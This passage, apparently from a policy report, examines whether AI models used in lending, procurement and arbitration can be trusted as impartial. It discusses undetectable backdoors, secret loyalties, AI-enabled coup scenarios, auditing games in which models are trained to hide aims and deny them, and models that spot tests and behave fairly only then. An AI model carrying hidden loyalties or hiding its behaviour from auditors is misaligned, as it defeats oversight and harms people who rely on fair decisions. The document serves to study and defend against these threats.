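The theorem covers favours that depend on a secret signal. Outside tests, such as submitting the same bid under two names, can still catch simpler favouritism. The theorem's co-author Or Zamir says in Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *Finding Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning* that builders can make models "biased in a way that is completely undetectable". If an auditor can read the weights, the 2022 proof supports his claim only for the simple models above.

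The theorem shows what a dishonest builder could do, but it is not evidence that any bank or ministry has such a model. Selling use of the backdoor would also leave evidence outside the model, because Snoogle would have to find customers, take their money and tell them what to write. Some customers would default on their loans, and one might confess. In the random-feature version, an investigator who obtained one customer's original and altered applications would have the key.

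### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson described a similar problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions a computer can run, so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it translated the Unix login program. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to every new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and anyone who read it would find nothing wrong.

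The moral of Ken Thompson's lecture was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). In the lecture's subtitle, he suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

Thompson hid his change in the compiled program, which people seldom read, but a patient reader could still have found it. In the white-box theorem, the bank can read everything and still not detect the backdoor. Thompson's attack also went wrong in practice. According to the notes in *Trusting Trust*, he confirmed carrying it out internally, and someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The theorem is about a backdoor without such mistakes, but a real builder might make some.

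A PhD dissertation later set out a defence against the compiler backdoor described in Thompson's lecture, which is to rebuild the suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one and compare the results. A bank can't easily do the same with a lending model, because two honest firms that train a model on the same data normally end up with different weights.

### Language models and other extensions

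Researchers have since tried to extend the theorem to models in actual use. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved a white-box version for models that developers scramble before release to protect trade secrets. In their language-model version, someone such as a dishonest bidder could hide the signal in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and the scrambling method is far too slow for practical use.

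Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, designed a backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An auditor cannot trigger it even with full access to the weights. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that it does not meet the stricter standard of white-box undetectability. An auditor might notice something odd without being able to find out what it does.

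Other work from 2026 deals with image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in modern networks that were already trained. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Their proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original with random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that no natural training process produces such a copy. Their own backdoor avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

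| Result | Models covered | What the auditor can examine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Decisions only | The check is visible in the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Simple networks with one random layer | Everything | One altered application can reveal the key |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Scrambled neural networks and language models | Everything | Honest developers must scramble their models too |
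| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Everything | The auditor may notice the backdoor |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Everything in the finished model | The proof uses a noisy copy as the clean model |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the others | Everything, with unlimited computing power | The key makes different inputs score alike and does not switch decisions |

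None of these results proves that an ordinary, unscrambled language model can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. A ministry that uses a language model to score bids should worry first about the black-box theorem, because most customers can only send a model questions and read its answers.

Outsiders who plant text in training data probably cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only by labeling its training examples to show which inputs should trigger the backdoor. The attack fails if the secret rule behind those labels is too hard for the model to learn. If the model can learn it, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

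Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, and with a hard one both stayed at chance. The defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor who suspects nothing will not have. But the result suggests that cryptographic concealment requires control over the weights or the random numbers, which a builder has and the owner of a propaganda website does not. Practical audits usually look for aims that someone planted through ordinary training, and these may be easier to find.

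### Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

A bank may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method never gives the model the real application, so Snoogle's customer gains nothing from his altered digits. Suppose the correct score depends on the applicant's figures in a roughly linear way, so that it changes at a steady rate along any straight line. The bank invents two random applicants whose figures lie on a line with the real applicant's, has the model score them, and extends the line to calculate the real applicant's score. It repeats this several times and takes the median.

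The method works however dishonest Snoogle is, as long as the model is accurate on typical applications, which the bank can check. But the correct answers must follow a simple pattern, such as a linear formula or a shallow decision tree, and someone must know how applications are distributed. The method also loses accuracy. In the basic linear version with five figures per applicant, it can guarantee a score within 10 points only if the model is usually within 0.1 points. A bank whose loans follow such a simple formula could probably train its own model without Snoogle. Nobody has shown that judging a tender follows such a pattern.

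Probably no defence can work for every kind of model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues showed in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that defenders with limited computing power cannot protect classes of models rich enough that a model's workings can be scrambled.

The most reliable remedy is to have a second party train a new model from scratch. This removes anything Snoogle hid in the old weights, but the bank must pay for the full training again and trust the second party. That party should also choose the new model's design, because *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes backdoors in a network's structure that remain after someone resets the weights.

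Training Snoogle's model a little further is cheaper but much less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a builder can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under further training by the standard method. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a model would at least notice that it had not changed, and would then have a good reason to return it.

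The bank could also alter each application slightly before scoring it, for example by adding random noise several times and averaging the scores. This works if the noise is much larger than the changes Snoogle sells. But if Snoogle knows how much noise to expect, it can design larger changes, and the noise needed to counter them may make the model useless for honest customers.

Standardizing a model's inputs might also help. The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical case in which tax evaders pay to learn which spelling of their address, such as "133 E 64th St.", makes a model accept their return. A tax office could convert all addresses to one format and round the amounts. A ministry would find it harder to standardize a 200-page bid. It could have another model reword the text, but that might change the bid's meaning, and the ministry would also have to trust the second model's builder.

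Finally, the bank could control the random numbers, since the random-feature backdoor depends entirely on them. It could supply them itself, make Snoogle prove that it drew them fairly, or have several servers generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. Snoogle would also have to prove that it used these numbers and followed an agreed training procedure. Proving this takes considerably more computing than the training itself. A bank that only rents Snoogle's computers can write the procedure, but a bank that hires Snoogle because it doesn't know how to build a lending model will probably have to let Snoogle write it.

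## Audits of models trained to hide an aim

Researchers have planted aims in models through ordinary training to test how often auditors would miss an aim that a builder had planted the same way. The auditors' success rates vary greatly, depending on what they could examine and how the researchers had trained the model.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is the hidden aim that most directly contradicts a claim of impartiality. It is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular actor (the principal), such as a construction firm, a party leader or a foreign government.

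Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which such loyalties differ. One is how often the loyalty becomes active, from a single narrow trigger to every conversation. The other is how wide a range of actions the model takes, from one fixed response to whatever it judges useful. A model that scores bids could combine them in four ways:

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses itself |
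|---|---|---|
| **Active only after a signal** | Adds five points if a bid contains a certain phrase | Looks for any way to help the firm once the phrase appears |
| **Active all the time** | Adds one point to every bid from the firm | Reads every tender for chances to help the firm, and holds back when helping looks risky |

A model with an ordinary backdoor takes a fixed action when it receives a signal. A model that secretly serves someone and chooses when and how to act is more like a corrupt official, and nobody knows yet whether a builder could reliably produce one. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that such a model has no fixed trigger for an auditor to reconstruct. But even when it decides to do nothing, the model has to work out whom it serves, what would help them and whether acting is safe. That reasoning may leave traces in its activations.

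### Who would want one, and whether it would work

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known case for worrying about secret loyalties in AI systems. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and many of them would refuse. AI systems that replaced them and were secretly loyal to one person would remove that obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies executives at leading AI companies as the people such systems would most likely serve, because they have authority over development and could order AI systems to do the technical work. Each loyal generation of models could then make the next one loyal, and a government might eventually buy one for its armed forces.

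States also have motives to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne list geopolitical competition, intelligence gathering and sabotage. They note that a state caught tampering faces diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions, whereas an insider faces criminal prosecution. A state may therefore accept a risk that would deter an insider.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Kwon and colleagues argue that public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with a loyalty that a developer writes into its published rules, but a secret one has to be found by technical means. They think this is feasible because a loyalty always has a particular beneficiary, so defenders know what to look for. As evidence of the threat, they mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views. This fits Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, which look unintended,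 so the example is weak. Their other evidence is stronger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested models made loyal to one politician. Auditors who could only question the models largely missed the loyalty, while inspecting the training data revealed planted examples.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could soon use such a loyalty to take over a country. Davidson and his co-authors say that their scenarios need far more capable AI than existed in April 2025, and that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult then. Part of the difficulty was that many people would have had to help, but AI agents now do much more of developers' work.

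The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises two technical obstacles to planting a secret loyalty. Training can misfire, so that a model meant to favour Kim Jong Un learns to support authoritarian governments in general, which exposes the loyalty. The essay reports little evidence of this so far. Later training can also gradually remove a loyalty, so one planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive the last three. One reader of the essay doubted that "loyalty" means much for software that lacks a person's continuity from one conversation to the next.

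These doubts matter less in procurement. A model can favor a firm just by adding two points to the firm's score each time its name appears. It doesn't need continuity, robots or the ability to train its successor. The essay's author expects someone planning a coup to wait until AI can automate AI research, but a bribed contractor has no reason to wait, because they can profit from the first rigged tender.

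### The auditing game of 2025

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams try to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden aim was to get high marks from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. The researchers taught it about these flaws with invented documents, and it developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing. To win, a team had to find the single aim behind the habits. An auditor of a procurement model would face a similar task. If the model favored bids with long bridges because one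 firm builds them, the auditor would have to find that reason as well as notice the preference.

Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The winners combined several methods. One was to examine the model with sparse autoencoders, which break its internal numbers down into patterns that people can often recognise, such as "flattery" or "computer code". Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had learned to hide its aim when writing as the assistant, but it could be worse at hiding it when writing as the user. The teams could also search the training data for anything that would explain the model's habits, and could find documents about reward models and their flaws.

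The training data mattered most in these audits. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the data that caused it.

The game leaves some doubt about how much each kind of access helped. One team had neither the weights nor the training data, while the others had both, so we can't tell which absence explains its failure. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The researchers had also made the training data unusually revealing by having it discuss the flaws openly. A dishonest contractor would try to avoid that, perhaps with innocent-looking examples like those in experiments on subliminal learning.

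### AI auditors and their success rates

Unlike people, who know the answer after playing an auditing game once, AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can run the same audit hundreds of times and compare tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) describes an agent that played Anthropic's game. It could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it settled on an early theory and stuck to it. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. That figure may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used this game while developing it.

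In 2026 Anthropic repeated the game without giving the auditor the training data. With ordinary interpretability tools, the auditor found the hidden aim less than 3% of the time. With natural language autoencoders, a new tool that turns a model's internal numbers into sentences, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Better tools can partly make up for missing data, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time offers little protection.

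A single game might be unusually easy or hard, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of these behaviours are kinds of partiality. Some models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. The team trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on sample conversations showing it, then trained all of them not to confess.

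An AI agent investigated each model and finished with ten guesses. It succeeded if any one of them was right, which is a generous standard. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when the benchmark came out, so a stronger investigator might do better.

| Audit | What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's game, human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
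| Anthropic's game, human team | Chat only | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic's game, AI agent (2025) | Chat, interpretability tools and training data | 13%, or 42% pooled |
| Anthropic's game, AI agent (2026) | Interpretability tools, no training data | Under 3%, or 12–15% with the new tool |
| AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | Best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| AuditBench | Introspection adapter, which needs the weights | 59% |

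In Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool, a second model wrote a wide variety of openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This tool did not use the model's internal numbers. Tools that did use them performed worse, and on the models that were best at hiding, they did slightly worse than chat alone. One reason was that agents used their tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Another reason was that some tools produced false leads. When the researchers adjusted a model's internal numbers to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it did not have.

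This is evidence against the view that an auditor with the weights will always beat one without them. But the best black-box tool still requires more access than many customers have, because it involves switching off the chat format, which a company that sells a chat service doesn't have to allow. The agents on AuditBench also had no access to the training data, which had been very useful in Anthropic's game.

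The audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and then had the more effective training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The models trained on documents were much easier to audit. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports finding 83% to 91% of their hidden behaviours with an improved honesty adjustment, but includes no test on the harder half of the models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a trained model with a reference version, which a ministry could do if its contractor had started from a public model. One of its two methods greatly improved detection in the document-trained models but hardly helped with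 the others.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that led each model to describe its own. When the add-on was attached to AuditBench models it had not been trained on, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as with the best black-box tool. They also tried it on a copy of the model from Anthropic's game. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of its 52 odd habits, compared with two without it, but it never stated the aim behind them.

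Another game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, used models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, including some that used the models' internals, failed to identify them reliably. Their own adapter did better. With it, 33.0% of these models' replies described deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of replies from models that had other hidden faults but not this one. A positive result from a tool like this needs confirming before anyone cancels a contract because of it.

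*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. This matters less for secret loyalties, since somebody has to plant them. The more serious limitation is that a real attacker can choose the training method that auditors handle worst.

A clean audit therefore lowers the probability that a model has a hidden aim, by an amount that depends on the detection rate. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that its scoring model has a hidden loyalty, and its auditor never flags a model that has none. If the auditor finds 58% of hidden aims, a clean report lowers the chance to about 2.2%. At a detection rate of 22%, the chance falls only to 3.9%, and at 90% it falls to 0.5%. If the loyalty were a backdoor with a cryptographic trigger, tests from outside the model would leave the chance at 5%.

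### The same bid under different names

An auditor looking for partiality has one advantage over an auditor looking for hidden aims in general: somebody has to benefit, so the auditor can list the candidates. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts roughly 25 high-priority principals for a leading model, such as senior officials in a few states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider brings the list to between 500 and 2,000. A ministry's list is usually much shorter, because the ministry knows who bids for its contracts.

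The natural test is to have the model score the same past bid under different bidders' names in separate conversations, so that only the beneficiary changes. Suppose the model's score for an identical bid varies from run to run with a standard deviation of four points. If the model scores 200 bids once under the name of the firm it may be favouring and once under another's, the average difference has a standard error of 0.4 points (4 × √2 ÷ √200). A favour of two points would be obvious, but a favour of half a point could easily be mistaken for chance. The auditor would need about 1,150 bids for half a point to equal three standard errors.

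The choice of comparison firm matters as much as the number of bids. A model may score a famous company above an unknown one because it has read good things about the famous one, even if nobody trained it to favour that company. The auditor therefore needs matched controls, meaning firms of similar size, age, nationality and reputation. If all the well-known firms gain two points, the model is biased towards fame. That is unfair to small bidders and worth fixing, but it is a different problem from loyalty to one company.

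A second control is to compare the altered model with an unaltered one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used this comparison to screen 13 models from AuditBench before trying to audit them. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven passed, and the paper's detection method worked on all seven. Since the other six showed their planted behaviour too weakly to pass, some failed audits may have failed because there was little to find.

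Testing many firms makes false alarms more likely. If a ministry tests 20 honest firms and suspects any whose result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, there is a 64% chance that it will suspect at least one. It should set a stricter threshold, or repeat the test on new bids for any firm that stands out.

An auditor can sometimes learn from the model itself who the beneficiary is. Agents that chatted normally with AuditBench's Anthropic-favouring models rarely discovered the favouritism, and none of the tools that read the models' internal numbers helped. Agents succeeded by having the models write users' messages. In some of these messages, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. This approach identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

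Name swaps can miss some kinds of favouritism. A model might help its principal only when two bids are nearly tied, so the auditor should include many close contests. It might help a firm by marking down its strongest rival. The beneficiary may also bid through a company that nobody has linked to it, as prosecutors allege happened in the Albanian tenders. And if the model responds to a signal hidden in the text of a bid, it will favour the bid with that text whatever name is on the cover.

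### When a model suspects a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during an audit as it does in normal use. Volkswagen's cars used special software to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. A language model may be able to recognise a test without such software, from details like an implausible company name or an oddly convenient dilemma.

Recent Claude models sometimes say that a scenario looks artificial, but a model that doesn't say so may still suspect it. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders to look for unspoken suspicions. In a test of whether Claude would do destructive things while programming, such as deleting important files, the tool found signs of suspicion in 16% of cases, although Claude never voiced any. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users who had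 allowed Anthropic to use their data. These figures are approximate because the tool sometimes produces false details, but the gap between tests and real use is large.

A model with a secret loyalty could hide it by scoring fairly whenever it suspects a test. If it normally gives its principal two extra points but recognises 26% of the test bids, the auditor will measure an average advantage of about 1.5 points, which is still easy to see. If it recognises 90%, the measured advantage falls to 0.2 points. Detecting an advantage one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many bids, so the auditor would need about 7,200 instead of the 72 that would be enough if the model recognised none of them.

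Procurement is a relatively good setting for realistic tests. Each conversation contains one bid, so the model cannot see that the auditor has submitted the same text under 20 names. A ministry also has thousands of genuine old bids to alter, and can send the altered versions through the same system as real bids during a normal working week. The auditor still has to keep the details consistent, because a bid dated 2023 from a firm founded in 2025 would look wrong to a careful human, and probably to a good model.

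Auditors can also check for unspoken suspicion, as Anthropic did, but only if they can read the model's internal numbers. The method produces hundreds of word fragments of explanation for each set of numbers it reads, so running it on every part of a 200-page bid would take too much computation to be practical.

### The access auditors get

*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that auditors may get less access to a model's internals and training data than they need to detect a hidden aim, and weaker AI than the developer has. The results above support the worry about access, especially to training data. Most buyers can use a model only through its normal interface, as the losing team did in 2025.

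Two developers gave selected outsiders more access in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

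OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which sets out agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for understanding what happens inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

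These arrangements improve on audits by the developers themselves. Someone who works inside a company can ask an engineer why a dataset changed last week, and talking to the model would not reveal the reason. An executive who wanted to train a loyalty into the model would also have to hide it from people he cannot simply promote or dismiss.

The developer's power to redact is a problem, though, when the audit finds a secret loyalty. Suppose an assessor finds that a model favours one of the developer's business partners. The developer could argue that the partner's name is confidential, and a competing bidder would then learn that the model favours somebody, but not whom. If the model is loyal to a senior executive, he may have a say in what gets redacted. Assessors could limit the damage by marking every redaction, giving the reason for it, and depositing the full report with a regulator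 or court. Delays matter as well. If a tender closes in six weeks and the assessor agrees to hold its findings for two months, the contract will already have been signed.

An assessment can leave out the question a bidder cares about. An assessor might spend months testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack and never compare how it treats two construction firms. Assessors inside OpenAI or Anthropic examine those companies' models, training and safeguards. They would not normally see the instructions that an agency like Albania's AKSHI adds later, or the examples that a contractor uses for fine-tuning. A ministry would need its own auditor to check those, with the right to see the data.

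### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

A bank does not pick its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them. An assessor that needs access to the next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if it takes no fee. If the developer could quietly decline to renew the agreement, it could discourage harsh reports without censoring them.

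Research on these audits also depends on developers. Anthropic or people in its fellowship programme carried out much of the work on auditing games, including AuditBench and the introspection adapters. This is unsurprising, since developers have the models and the computing power, and both teams released their models and code for others to check. But an auditor who relied on a tool that a developer built and kept private would have to trust the developer about the tool as well as the model.

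Having the buyer choose the auditor solves this problem if the ministry wants an honest model and hires a tough auditor, but a minister who arranged the bias will hire a friend. The losing bidders have the strongest motive to find favouritism, as the electricity companies and railways had when they attacked the US Army Corps of Engineers' figures. They also have a motive to allege it falsely, so they should probably be able to demand an audit but not to conduct it alone.

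A national audit office, or another body that answers to parliament, could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one by lot for each system. A small levy on contracts could pay for the audits. If a ministry awards 1,000 contracts a year worth 1 million euros each, a levy of 500 euros per contract would raise 500,000 euros a year. The auditor would get the same fee whatever it found, and neither the developer nor the ministry could refuse to hire it again. Somebody would still have to decide who belongs on the list, and a determined government could fill it with allies. The office could make that harder by admitting foreign auditors and by having a second auditor, also drawn by lot, repeat a few audits each year.

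## An AI arbitrator and checks on its decisions

Auditors can also check a system's decisions instead of the model behind them, which requires less help from its builders. Arbitration, a private alternative to court, is a good example. Both sides let a neutral person, the arbitrator, settle their dispute, and the loser usually cannot appeal just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit founded in 1926, handles more than half a million cases a year. In November 2025 it began offering an AI Arbitrator, which drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to sign.

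### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

At first the system took only two-party construction disputes that needed no live witnesses, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The National Law Review puts the limit on claims at $25,000. A dispute over a subcontractor's unpaid invoice might qualify, but not one that depends on which of two site managers is lying.

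The AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. It runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an excerpt from a feature in The Verge. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that the builders trained it on more than 1,500 of the AAA's past construction awards (arbitrators' decisions) and on expert-labelled examples. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the models work from a defined set of texts and carefully written prompts. Staff at the AAA, QuantumBlack and OpenAI can therefore affect what the system drafts.

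Both sides have to agree to use an AI arbitrator. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the other side has ten business days to accept. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back and can use ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it. If it accepts, each side uploads its arguments and evidence, and the software summarises them for both sides to correct. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.

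The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and must normally deliver the award within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft. They therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything before signing the award.

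The AAA describes the AI's role in different ways. Parties who accept the rules consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision". An AAA official quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) said the system was "designed to replicate a human judgment". On its website, however, the AAA describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summary, and promises "100% Human Judgment". Which description is more accurate depends on how often the human arbitrators change the AI's drafts.

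Little is publicly known about the system's record. In February 2026 it had one case on its docket, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview with the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack. The AAA advertises decisions that come 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. But the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the system opened to the public, so they probably come from tests. None of the AAA's accounts gives the number of awards issued or how often claimants won.

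The American Arbitration Association (AAA) extended the system to commercial disputes during 2026. In April, the law firm Dechert still described this as a plan. In July, the system accepted only claims for money and offered no binding arbitration in California, according to the AAA's *Release Notes*. The notes also list a known fault in which a page of case highlights may wrongly show that the claimant filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page could overlook the claimant's whole argument. The AAA invites users who see the fault to get in touch so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything.

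### Where partiality could enter

The system learned from past awards, so it may have learned their faults too. Lawyers and consultants raised this concern when the legal publication Mealey's (2026) asked them about the system. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, Alexander Colvin (2011) examined 3,945 of the AAA's employment cases and found that employers won more often, and paid less when they lost, if they had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once. The arbitrators may have wanted repeat business, or experienced employers may have settled the cases they expected to lose. Either way, a model trained on such awards could learn to favour large employers. Construction awards may not show the same pattern, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

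The parties can't check what an AI arbitrator was trained on, because the awards are confidential. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) warns that the training data may be incomplete, selective or curated by the institution. This could happen without bad intent. If staff chose the awards with the fullest reasoning, they would probably get more cases in which both sides had lawyers, and the data would include few small builders who represented themselves.

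The AAA also depends on the companies that write arbitration clauses. It is a nonprofit, but it relies on fees, and a company that dislikes its decisions can name another provider in its next contract or go back to court. McCormack told The Verge that she thought Amazon had recently returned to court for many of its consumer contracts. As a safeguard, the AAA requires businesses that use its clauses to file their contracts and meet its standards of due process. McCormack also argues that people are far more likely to get a hearing in arbitration than in court.

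Consent may mean less if the AI arbitrator becomes widely used. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) predicts that companies will try writing it into their contracts. A subcontractor who needed the work would then agree to use it before any dispute existed.

Companies could shop for a favourable model. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, tests how much the choice of model matters. Its writers are two executives and a board member of Kleros, a firm that settles disputes with panels of crowdsourced jurors. They had AI models decide 99 disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers, using the same rules as the human jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results.

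The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, decided 11 of the cases differently, and ten of those changes favoured the company. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. The older version ruled for the customer because Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised the payment. The newer version also found Lemon's defence weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

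Lemon's share of wins rose from 86% to 95% with the newer version, though as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to help it. A company that knew this could name the newer version in its contracts. Kleros recommends panels of several models, but it sells decisions by panels and so has an interest in showing that single models are unreliable. Panels would help if their models favored different sides, but all three versions in this test ruled for the company in at least 85% of cases. The AAA's July release notes cover details as minor as its web page footer, but they don't name the version of OpenAI's models in use.

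### Whether reviewers overrule the draft

The AAA's main safeguard is the human arbitrator. It trains arbitrators to review the AI's work, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, and lists 17 of them on its website. But the software picks the arbitrator for each case, so a builder able to change the selection method could send certain cases to arbitrators who rarely alter a draft. The arbitrator also has limited time. The $2,500 fee covers the AAA's costs as well as the arbitrator's pay, and at $400 an hour even the whole fee would pay for little more than six hours.

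Mealey's experts warned that the human reviewer could become a passive endorser of the AI's decisions. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know whether the reviewer confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. The AAA's accounts of the system don't include even an overall rate at which reviewers confirm or overturn decisions.

Evidence from other systems is mixed on how closely people follow automated assessments. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). In Kentucky, a law requiring judges to consider a risk score before setting bail changed their decisions at first, but they drifted back to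 their old habits, according to *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018).

An arbitrator with a finished draft and a deadline is probably closer to the Polish clerks, or to the résumé screeners who usually followed biased advice. But arbitrators are experienced professionals who sign the award in their own name.

Even a published rate would be hard to interpret, because good drafts need few changes. The AAA could learn more by planting serious errors in drafts for old cases and giving the drafts to reviewers as if they were new. If 17 arbitrators each reviewed five such drafts and together corrected 34 of the 85, customers would know that reviewers miss most serious errors.

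Courts can step in only when someone notices a problem. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. It raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance in an award with no glaring mistakes, such as invented cases. A party that had agreed to a preliminary decision by AI would probably find it even harder to complain.

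The AAA says that accountability stays with the human arbitrator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges' legitimacy depends partly on appeals and penalties for misconduct. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator agree that they cannot hold the AAA or the arbitrator liable, or call either to testify. Ordinary arbitrators have long had similar protection, but their mistakes affect only their own cases, while a fault in the software could affect every award it drafts.

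### Running a case again with the parties exchanged

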